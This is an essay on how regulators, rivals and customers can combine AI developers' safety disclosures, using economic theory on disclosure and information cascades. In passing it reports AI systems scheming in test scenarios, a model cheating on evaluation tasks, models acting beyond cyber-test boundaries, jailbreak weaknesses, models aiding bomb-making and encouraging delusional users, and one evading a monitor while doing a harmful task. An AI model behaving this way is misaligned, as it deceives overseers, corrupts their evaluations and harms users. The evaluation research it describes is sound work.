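# Reading and combining the safety evaluations and incident reports of rival AI developers

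## What AI developers disclose about safety, and what a reader must infer from it

Safety disclosures are the evaluation results, safety scores and incident reports that outsiders can use to learn how dangerous an AI company's models may be. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train and release the most advanced models. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and whether it pursues goals nobody gave it. Much of this testing stays inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

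Developers train their models by similar methods and sell them for similar work, so a flaw that one company finds in its own model is some evidence about its rivals' models too. Yet no developer sees the others' full results, and outsiders see only what is published. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anyone who wants to judge the overall risk therefore has to combine partial disclosures, most of them released by parties with something to gain or lose.

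No published experiment seems to have tested how well readers draw inferences from AI safety disclosures. The theory comes from economics, and the existing experiments come from laboratory markets and other industries, so applying either to AI requires further argument.

### Five kinds of evidence, and who controls them

Readers usually start with the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The developer decides what to include. The card describes the model at launch, and later results may be published elsewhere or not at all. OpenAI opened a web page for periodic updates in May 2025, but Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that the company called the contents only a "snapshot" and referred readers to its system cards for detail.

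Developers test each other's models much more rarely. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal tests for misalignment (behaviour at odds with what a model's makers and users intend) on the other's models, in simulated settings and with some safeguards switched off. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI's o3 looked better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. Both companies shared their findings that August. The tester writes the report in such a case, but presumably neither company could have tested the other's models with safeguards off without its agreement.

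Outside evaluators and government institutes supply another kind of evidence, for which it is hardest to tell who controls publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the contracts its testers sign. Testers accept a non-disclosure agreement and must get written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI offers to pay them, though it says no payment depends on the result. METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement. METR (2026) said that OpenAI's review had changed none of METR's conclusions. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

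These terms were in dispute through the autumn of 2026, after both companies had promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what those evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a much looser arrangement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions,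 which METR can object to in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need approval to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, whose staff may publish after the company has redacted confidential material. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors' access was narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. One of the four is Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organisation may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Two reports by respected outside evaluators can therefore be produced under very different terms, and a reader has to look for those terms before comparing the findings.

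Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models before release, under voluntary agreements described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). Some of what they and other outside testers find reaches the public through the developer. In questionnaire answers printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

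A safety score is a grade or number that an outside body gives a developer or a model. Publishing one takes less permission, because the outside body decides when to do it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, uses an independent review panel for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Gray Swan (2026), a security company, pays for its public tests itself and also runs private ones for developers. The drawback of this independence is that scorers often have only public material to grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, gives percentage marks to developers' written safety policies and enters 0% where it finds no relevant passage. A 0% therefore describes the text and is only indirect evidence of the company's practice.

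The last source is the incident report, a public account of an AI system causing harm or acting without authorisation, in testing or in use. The developer often holds the logs, even when somebody else noticed the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI published an account of incidents in which models had acted beyond the boundaries of cyber evaluations (OpenAI, 2026). Two outside testing partners had identified the incidents.

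### Who reads them, and to decide what

Rival developers read disclosures to learn whether they have the same flaw, and whether to add a safeguard, delay a release or hurry one. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that a company that publicly demonstrates careful practice may push others to match it, because they want to look "best in class". They also suggest that a company that reveals a large shift of computing power towards its own AI research may make competitors feel they have to speed up. It is unclear how much developers use each other's reports. The reporting form in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question on whether organisations use incident reports from others to identify risks, and at least one organisation answered yes without giving details.

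Regulators decide whether to investigate, sue or write new rules. They see some information that the public does not. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's law SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Regulators also act on information that has become public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general citing one well-known incident as just one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

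A business customer only has to decide which model to buy, for which tasks, and how closely to monitor it. Investors have to price the risk of lawsuits, halted releases and lost customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, so a bad safety finding could be expensive. The public decides what to use, whom to trust and whether to support regulation.

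The same safety disclosure may serve one reader well and another badly. A customer who has already decided to buy a model mainly needs to know how the models rank on safety. A regulator needs to know how dangerous they are in absolute terms, because even if the ranking is accurate, all of the models or none of them could be too dangerous to release.

### Signals, herding and signalling

In economics, a private signal is evidence that one party has and others lack, such as an unpublished test result at Google. If Google publishes the result in a system card, it becomes a public signal, meaning that everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can too. An investor reading a published incident report therefore has to consider both the incident and how customers, regulators and other investors will react to the report.

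Information aggregation means combining many private signals into one belief, price or decision that reflects them all. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that using resources well depends on bringing together information scattered among many people. The survey explains that when each person in a sequence sees the evidence of everyone who came before, beliefs get arbitrarily close to the truth as the sequence grows. When each person sees only what earlier people did, learning can stop after a few steps because people start to follow their predecessors regardless of their own evidence, which is called an information cascade. AI disclosures fall somewhere between these two cases, since a detailed system card shows some of the evidence, while a rival's release of a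 similar model shows only an action.

Economists use the word "herding" in several ways. The sense that matters for safety is doing what others do while giving one's own evidence too little weight or none. Developers can agree without herding, as when five of them each find the same flaw and fix it.

Signalling means taking a visible action in order to change what others believe about you. A developer that invites outside testers may learn something about its model, and it also shows the world that it is the sort of company that invites testers. OpenAI is open about wanting both to validate its safety claims and to foster trust in the depth of its evaluations. This isn't dishonest, but it leaves the reader unsure how much of a disclosure is about the danger and how much is about the company.

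### Three tests that agree

The arithmetic of pooling is simple under ideal conditions. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a class of model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Three developers each run a test that is right 70% of the time, meaning that it produces a warning in 70% of cases where the class is dangerous and 30% of cases where it is safe. A warning is 7/3 times as likely if the class is dangerous, so under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the regulator multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3 for each warning.

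- Before any test the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.
- One warning makes them 7 to 3, or 70%.
- Two make them (7/3)², about 5.4 to 1, or 84%.
- Three make them (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

If the regulator will only act above 90%, no single developer's result is enough, and the three together are.

Three tests like these all agree only 37% of the time, though, and otherwise split two to one. In the simplest model that Bikhchandani and colleagues present, which has the same structure, a signal on one side exactly cancels a signal on the other. Two warnings and one clean result therefore leave the regulator at 70%, the same as a single warning would. Over all possible outcomes, following the majority of three tests gives the right answer 78% of the time, a useful but modest gain over the 70% for one test.

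Even that gain depends on conditions that real disclosures may not meet. The tests must be independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely. OpenAI includes summaries of outside evaluations in its system cards, and the evaluators often publish fuller versions themselves. A reader who counts the summary and the fuller version as separate warnings gets 84%, when the evidence supports 70%. METR has also assessed both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's risk reports, so results about different companies can miss the same problems because they come from the same evaluator.

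Developers have to be honest in their reports, including about what they leave out. If they had run five tests and left two clean results unpublished, the three warnings would again be worth only 70%. In practice, companies would probably be slower to publish warnings than clean results, which would make the public record look too reassuring. Outsiders have trouble checking the reports. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it saw unredacted internal material and asked the company to confirm some key assumptions, but could not publish the answers.

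Comparable methods are perhaps the hardest condition to meet. The example assumes that all three tests measure the same thing, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a survey of 100 published model cards, found technical categories in more than 90% of them and safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. Even a single test can give very different results depending on how evaluators score it. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated often. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement.

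Finally, the reader has to know how accurate the tests are. Three warnings support a belief of 93% if each test is right 70% of the time, but only 77% if each is right 60% of the time. If the tests produce warnings for 70% of dangerous classes but also for 60% of safe ones, the figure falls to 61%. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. For rare and severe harms, there is little record of past outcomes to check a test against, so readers mostly have to guess the 70% used in the example.

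Readers also have to choose a starting probability. One who began at 10% would reach only 59% after the same three warnings, so two careful readers can disagree about a disclosure without either having misread it.

There are three main views on what happens when people try to judge risk from real disclosures. The most hopeful is that disclosures pool what developers separately know, imperfectly but well enough for outsiders to judge the risk better than they could from any one company's evidence. Others expect disclosures to cause herding, because readers give too much weight to what everyone can see and neglect what they know themselves. The third view is that a disclosure is mostly a signal about the company that made it, such as its candour or its wish to be trusted, and provides little evidence about the danger.

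## The case that disclosures pool scattered knowledge about risk

The hope that safety disclosures can pool scattered knowledge about risk rests on an argument about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a central board could not gather an economy's scattered and often contradictory knowledge fast enough to be useful.

Hayek's example was tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for it, or a mine closes. A few people learn of this and change what they buy and sell, the price goes up, and manufacturers all over the world start to economise on tin. Most of them never find out what happened, and they don't have to, because the price already reflects it. This is why Hayek compared prices to a system of telecommunications.

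Knowledge about AI risk is similarly scattered, and not only among developers. A customer, for example, may have watched an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) delete the wrong files. On Hayek's reasoning, society can respond to this knowledge without anyone first collecting all of it. If one developer publishes a way to get past its safeguards, its rivals can check their own models, customers can keep those models away from sensitive work, and a regulator can ask whether anyone else has the problem.

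Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although someone has to choose the experts well. Many findings about AI models are scientific in his sense, because they carry over from one company to another. For these, giving a government institute full access to every developer might work better than relying on readers to piece together the public reports. Hayek's argument is stronger for local knowledge, such as a customer's odd experience with one deployment, which no panel would think to ask about.

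AI risk also has no price that works like the price of tin. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained that prices transmit information when a future event will reward people for trading on it, as a wheat shortage rewards those who bought early. Hidden product quality is different, because the seller may know it and gain by keeping quiet. Unlike prices, however, disclosures can explain the cause of a problem. A manufacturer can use less tin without knowing why it is scarce, but a developer that hears about a rival's flaw needs to know the cause to fix its own model. The case for pooling still needs an explanation of why developers would disclose things that make them look bad.

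### Why silence should count against a developer

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), the latter in *Good News and Bad News*, both explained why sellers might disclose information voluntarily. If buyers treat silence as bad news, every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose. Economists now call this unravelling. Both wrote about ordinary sellers and buyers, so applying the argument to AI developers extends it.

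Grossman's example is a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it, because the buyer can count them later. If the seller labels the box "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer should assume that it is empty.

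Suppose that many AI developers have safety levels spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each knows its own level, can prove it at no cost, and wants readers to think it as safe as possible. Readers who know nothing else assume a silent developer is average, at 50, so every developer above 50 does better by disclosing. This leaves only the lower half silent, with an average of 25, so developers between 25 and 50 now want to disclose as well. The same reasoning then applies to each lower group in turn.

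| What readers take silence to mean | Who now gains by disclosing | True average of those still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Developers above 50 | 25 |
| 25 | Those between 25 and 50 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | Those between 12.5 and 25 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | Those between 6.25 and 12.5 | About 3.1 |

After seven rounds, only developers below 0.8 are still silent. The reasoning continues until the only developer with nothing to gain by speaking is one at exactly 0. The rounds are steps in an argument, so if readers and developers can both follow it, they reach its conclusion immediately.

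Milgrom's proof reaches the same result without any rounds. A developer can always get the rating it deserves by disclosing everything, so no developer's rating is too low. Since rational readers' ratings are right on average, none can be too high either.

Grossman showed that even a monopolist with no repeat customers would disclose everything, because buyers would be suspicious of a seller that withheld information. This strengthens the case for pooling in AI, where there are only a handful of leading developers. It also means developers do not have to be candid or public-spirited for pooling to work. In Grossman's model, a law against lying is enough, and a law that compels disclosure adds nothing.

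### Which of the assumptions hold for AI

The model assumes that a developer loses nothing by disclosing. Suppose instead that it loses the equivalent of 10 points on the safety scale. A developer at 20 that discloses is left with 10, and if everyone below 20 stays silent, silence is also worth 10. Developers below 20 therefore stay silent. If the loss is 25 points, half of all developers stay silent. AI developers do face losses of this kind. Anthropic cites misuse and commercial risks, and a published finding may also end up in a lawsuit. The loss may well be greatest for the most alarming findings, because a working method of misuse is what a developer should be least willing to publish.

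Disclosures also have to be verifiable. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our safest model yet" is also too vague. A test score is easier to check, but only if outsiders can rerun the test and agree on how to score it, which was the difficulty with METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

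Grossman suggested that when buyers cannot check quality, a seller could offer a warranty against something buyers can observe later, such as a car breaking down. AI developers could similarly accept liability for harm. This might work for harms such as deleted files, but a warranty against a catastrophe is worth little if the company could never pay out.

A less obvious assumption is that readers know the evidence exists. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he noted that a seller might be better able to conceal things if buyers did not know how much information it had. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a good result announces it, but a seller with a bad one says nothing and buyers cannot tell it from a seller with no result, so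 some information always stays hidden.

The example of developers scored from 0 to 100 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a random one in four has no usable result, and that readers know this proportion but not which developers they are. Developers with results below 33 will now keep quiet. Half of the silent developers have no result and average 50, while the other half are hiding results that average about 17. Readers therefore rate a silent developer at about 33, so a developer with a result of 33 gains nothing by disclosing it. Even perfectly rational readers rate the developers hiding results at about twice their true average.

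This is probably the weakest assumption for AI. Outsiders rarely have a complete list of the tests a developer ran. A developer may also have a respectable reason for silence, such as the danger of publishing, and outsiders can't easily distinguish that from hiding a bad result, just as they can't when the test might have been inconclusive. It would help to have someone who can see what a developer left out. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic might make this possible, provided that METR looks for omissions and reports them.

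Finally, readers have to be sceptical enough, and economists have run experiments to test whether they are. If readers assume that a silent developer scores 50 and never revise that assumption, every developer below 50 can stay silent, and readers will overrate the silent ones by 25 points on average. Readers also have limited time. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can take in only a certain number of facts, the seller will report that number of the most favourable ones. If a developer ran 20 comparable tests and its launch announcement has room for five, a sceptical reader should assume that none of the other 15 went better than the worst of the five, but few customers are likely to do so.

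### What rivals can add

Rivalry might make up for some of this. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision-maker can rely on people with a stake in the decision. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, competition between the interested parties may be unnecessary, because unravelling already brings the facts out. Otherwise, competition is not enough in general, but it can be enough when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Somebody then has both a reason and the evidence to correct the decision-maker whenever a wrong conclusion is about to be reached.

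Suppose OpenAI keeps quiet about a weakness in one of its models. Anthropic competes for the same customers, and it can test the model through the interface OpenAI sells to programmers. If Anthropic finds the weakness and publishes it, even customers who didn't take OpenAI's silence as a warning can learn about it.

But the two companies' interests conflict only over which is safer. If all their models are dangerous, both stand to lose business when the public finds out, and neither has an obvious commercial reason to say so. Rivalry should therefore produce an accurate ranking, which customers need, more reliably than an accurate estimate of absolute danger, which regulators need. Plaintiffs, journalists and safety nonprofits may want to correct an overly optimistic picture of the whole industry, but they mostly lack the evidence.

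In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica studied parties that choose what information to produce, and found that competition can lead to more information or to less. Competitors are sure to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever each wants the audience to believe, if and only if each can add, acting alone, any information the others have left out. Whether an extra competitor is sure to help depends on the same condition.

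AI developers come fairly close to meeting it for models on sale, since rivals can buy access, but they do not meet it at all for models they use only internally.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

The 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic gives some idea of what rivals can learn this way. Relations between the companies were poor at the time. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in August, after OpenAI programmers allegedly broke its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. The companies still published their results on the same day, 27 August. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

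OpenAI's report covers four kinds of test:

- **Conflicting instructions.** OpenAI checked whether models keep to the rules set by the business deploying them when a user pushes against those rules. The Claude models did very well, slightly better than o3 on direct conflicts.
- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The Claude models were most vulnerable to requests put in the past tense, such as asking how people used to do something harmful. Their scores were a little below those of o3 and o4-mini, but after checking many of the errors by hand, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to mistakes by its automatic grader.
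- **Made-up facts.** With web browsing turned off, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions. They made fewer false statements than o3 and also gave fewer correct answers.
- **Scheming**, meaning deception or sabotage in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI ran 13 artificial scenarios 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, Opus 4 did worse with its step-by-step reasoning switched on than off, and there was almost no difference between the two companies overall.

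Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented unusual situations and held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. When their instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with bomb-making and planning terrorist attacks, often in response to a simple request. Models from both companies, especially GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed to be having delusions.

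The best evidence for pooling comes from a behaviour that Anthropic had already disclosed. In its system card for Claude 4, the company reported that the model sometimes tried to expose apparent wrongdoing without being told to, for instance by writing to journalists. After the joint exercise, Anthropic reported that every OpenAI model it tested occasionally did this too, and that Claude Opus 4 did it only modestly more often. OpenAI's models also produced the odd spiritual language that Claude produces in very long conversations, though more rarely. A reader of the Claude 4 system card could therefore have correctly suspected OpenAI's models of the same habits.

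It is harder to tell how much the companies themselves learned. OpenAI wrote that its own tests had already shown its reasoning models' strengths, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was working on. It had also reported publicly that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. Much of the exercise therefore confirmed what OpenAI already knew, though it valued the tests in areas it had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. Outsiders probably gained more than either company, because they had not seen the internal results that Anthropic's findings confirmed.

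Anyone who read only the opening paragraph of Anthropic's report, though, would have thought too highly of o4-mini. That paragraph says that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but the report later groups o4-mini with the models that did worse than Claude on many measures. OpenAI's scheming tests also produced a weak result for o4-mini.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using them in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it could not run tests that depend on that reasoning. OpenAI's testers had developed some of their attacks against OpenAI's own models, which may have made Claude look better than it was. According to VentureBeat, the companies believed the exercise would help businesses choose suitable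 models, but these limitations make it a weak basis for choosing. The results also came late for that purpose, after OpenAI had replaced its main models with GPT-5.

The exercise was also more cooperative than the contest Milgrom and Roberts had in mind. The companies agreed to it beforehand, relaxed some safeguards for each other and exchanged results before publishing. Neither used it just to make the other look bad. Anthropic reported, for example, that its own models were much better than OpenAI's at carrying out a harmful task without a monitor noticing, although it attributed most of the difference to its testing setup. The exercise therefore shows that rivals can find useful things when they cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that competition alone would lead them to look.

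Anthropic wrote that it expected closely coordinated exercises to be a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. It saw more promise in releasing test materials for anyone to use, and had already released several sets. OpenAI wanted more standardised testing tools, and thought independent evaluators such as the American and British government institutes could be particularly useful here.

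### The argument for publishing more

Anthropic's reasons for openness are close to Hayek's. It says that publishing misalignment research late or not at all can create blind spots. No single team can explore every way to design a test scenario, but when a team publishes its tests, other people can try designs it did not think of.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument for disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. They call transparency about these companies' practices an essential public good, needed to hold the companies to proper governance, limit harm and promote competition. They hope the index will help policymakers, journalists, customers and investors, who can then pressure the companies.

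Asking companies for information does seem to get them to disclose more. For the 2024 edition, the index team had companies submit reports on themselves, and the companies published new information on almost 17 of the 100 items on average. But in 2025, the average score fell from 58 to 40. The team had changed many of the items, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

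The large developers are the hardest case for the unravelling argument to explain. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If readers were as suspicious as Grossman's apple buyers, they would assume the worst about everything a company left out, and a middling score would be uncomfortable. These companies seem to lose little by leaving things out. The index covers much more than safety, however, and companies do tend to publish evaluations of risk, though often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them.

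Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is poor, and they suggest that governments consider intervening. Their view conflicts with Grossman's model, in which buyers' suspicion and a law against lying are enough to make sellers disclose.

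## The case that disclosures cause herding

Even if developers disclose a good deal, readers may combine it badly. Economists have two main explanations for why readers might herd. First, people who decide in turn can learn so much from earlier decisions that they stop using their own evidence. Second, people want their judgements to be close to everyone else's, so they rely too heavily on information everyone can see. Economists developed these theories with consumers, farmers and investors in mind, so applying them to AI developers is an extension.

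### Nine developers deciding in turn

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explained how sensible people can all make the same mistake even when they have enough evidence between them to avoid it. One of its examples is an academic paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows this will lean towards rejecting it too, and a third rejection will then count against the paper at a fourth journal. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar theory in 1992.

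Suppose developers decide one after another whether to release a similar class of model. As in the earlier pooling example, the starting odds are even and each developer's test is right 70% of the time. But now developers can see whether the earlier ones released, but not what their tests found. A wrong release and a wrong delay are equally bad, so a developer releases if the class is more likely safe than not. If the odds are even, it follows its own test.

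- The first developer has only its own test. It releases after a clean result and delays after a warning, so everyone can work out from its decision what the test found.
- If the first developer released, the second infers a clean result. It releases if its own test is also clean. If its own test produces a warning, the two results cancel out, so it follows its own test and delays.
- If both released, the third developer infers two clean results, which put the odds at 49 to 9 in favour of safety. A warning from its own test only brings the odds down to 7 to 3, so it releases anyway.

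The third developer would have released whatever its test found, so the fourth learns nothing from that release. The fourth is then in the same position as the third and makes the same choice, as does every developer after it. This is an information cascade, and it happens without any developer being foolish or wanting to conform.

If the class is dangerous, the first two tests are both clean 9% of the time, which starts a cascade of releases. Both produce warnings 49% of the time, which starts a cascade of delays. Otherwise the results cancel out and the process begins again with the next two developers. The eventual cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%. Following the majority of nine pooled tests would be wrong about 9.9% of the time. Adding more developers to the queue helps little, because even an endless queue is only slightly more accurate than the majority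 of five pooled tests, which is wrong 16.3% of the time.

The 15.5% figure depends on what developers do when the odds are even. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed in 1992 that people then toss a coin, and with that assumption their formula gives a wrong cascade 24.7% of the time. Tossing a coin raises the rate because the second developer may release despite a warning, and the third cannot tell when it has.

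The order of the results can determine whether developers release. Suppose nine developers run tests, and the first two results are clean while the other seven are warnings. All nine developers release, even though their combined results put the odds that the class is dangerous at 69 to 1. If the two clean results had come last, all nine would have delayed.

Something like this may happen in medicine. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had turned those kidneys down.

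### Seeing a decision and seeing the evidence

In the example, nine developers release similar models, but their releases are worth only two clean tests, or odds of safety of 49 to 9, because the last seven would have released whatever their own tests showed. A regulator who counted the releases as nine clean tests would put the odds at about 2,000 to 1.

If developers published their test results, the third developer's warning would be useful to others even though that developer released its model. The fourth would see two clean results and one warning. If its own test also gave a warning, the odds would be even again, so it would follow its own test and delay. Cascade theory therefore partly supports publishing more, as long as developers publish evidence and not just conclusions. Others learn little from a statement that a model "meets our safety standard" beyond what they could infer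 from the release, since a developer that thought otherwise would presumably have delayed.

Developers can still herd on a wrong conclusion if each shares its results with only one other. The 2021 survey describes a version of the model in which everyone sees all the earlier decisions and also the private evidence of the person immediately before them. Wrong cascades can still form and last forever, because the record of earlier decisions eventually outweighs even two pieces of evidence. So when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, it mattered that they published the findings, because after a private exchange other developers could have learned only from the two companies' decisions.

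More accurate evidence can also make the outcome worse. If the first developer's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second developer does best to copy the first, and so does everyone after it, so they are all wrong together 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a public report can have the same effect if it comes out before anyone has decided. If the report is right 71% of the time, every developer follows it, whatever its own test shows. The first two developers are slightly better off than without the report, and all the later ones are worse off. The report would have to be right about 85% of the time to benefit developers late in the queue.

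This should worry anyone who wants to publish a rough safety score as early as possible. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested that early reports about the benefits of oat bran and fish oil might have done more harm than good by starting fads. But they also proved that once a cascade has begun, everyone welcomes new public information, because people's decisions no longer reveal anything that it could crowd out. The same report could therefore be harmful before developers have committed themselves and helpful afterwards.

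One old remedy is to hear from the experts last. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the senior judges would not sway the rest. A panel assessing an AI model could collect its members' opinions before showing them the best-known evaluator's findings.

Cascades also weaken the incentive to run tests. The third developer in the example will release regardless of what its test finds, so it gains nothing from paying for the test. According to the survey, people eventually stop collecting private evidence if it costs even a little. AI developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults they can fix, so cascades would probably make their testing less thorough but not end it.

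### If a wrong release costs more than a wrong delay

Releasing a dangerous model could do far more damage than holding back a safe one for a few months, so it is unrealistic to treat the two mistakes as equally bad. If a wrong release is twice as bad as a wrong delay, a developer needs odds of better than 2 to 1 in favour of safety before it will release. The first developer will still release after a single clean test. But if the first developer delays, the second will delay even after a clean result, because the odds are then only even. One warning can therefore start a cascade of delays, while a cascade of releases still requires two clean results in a row.

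| Cost of a wrong release, compared with a wrong delay | Chance that developers end up releasing a dangerous class | Chance that they end up holding back a safe class |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Twice as high | 11.4% | 38.0% |
| Nine times as high | 0% | 100% |

If releasing an unsafe class is nine times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer has to be more than 90% sure that the class is safe before it releases. No single test can make it that sure, so the first developer delays whatever its test finds. The second learns nothing from that delay, so it delays too, as does every developer after it, even though they might have dozens of clean results between them. If they published their results, a release would be justified once clean results outnumbered warnings by three.

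The table assumes that developers consider all the harm a wrong release would do. They may not, since much of that harm would fall on other people, while a delay would lose them customers. If developers regard a wrong delay as three times as bad as a wrong release, they will all release after a warning, even the first in the queue. From outside this looks exactly like a cascade of releases, but the cause is commercial, and publishing the test results would not change the developers' minds, though it might change a regulator's.

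### Why cascades may break, or never start

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. After 100 releases in a row, the public evidence in the example is still only two clean tests. If someone publishes one warning of the same quality, the next developer starts from odds of 7 to 3 and goes back to following its own test. An incident report could have this effect. An observer might then think developers had overreacted to a single incident, when they had never had much reason for confidence.

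A few such disclosures can make a large difference. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often people end up in the correct cascade by the thousandth decision when each private signal is right 75% of the time. With no public information, they do so 81% of the time. One public release of evidence per 1,000 decisions, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. In AI, useful public evidence surely comes out more often than once per 100 release decisions, so a strict cascade like the one in the example is unlikely to last long. But the calculation, like the earlier pooling example, assumes that the disclosures are independent.

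Some tests also give much stronger evidence than others. A test that is right 70% of the time can change the odds by a factor of only 7/3, so once the public evidence is stronger than that, no result can change a developer's mind. The economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that people eventually learn the truth if private evidence is occasionally strong enough to outweigh any history of earlier decisions, and that otherwise they may not. AI tests seem to provide such strong evidence mainly of danger. A model that breaks into a secure network during a test comes close to proving that it can, but even many failed attempts don't prove that it can't. Mistaken releases should therefore come to light more reliably than mistaken delays. This is only partly reassuring, because the learning can be very slow and the decisive evidence might be a disaster.

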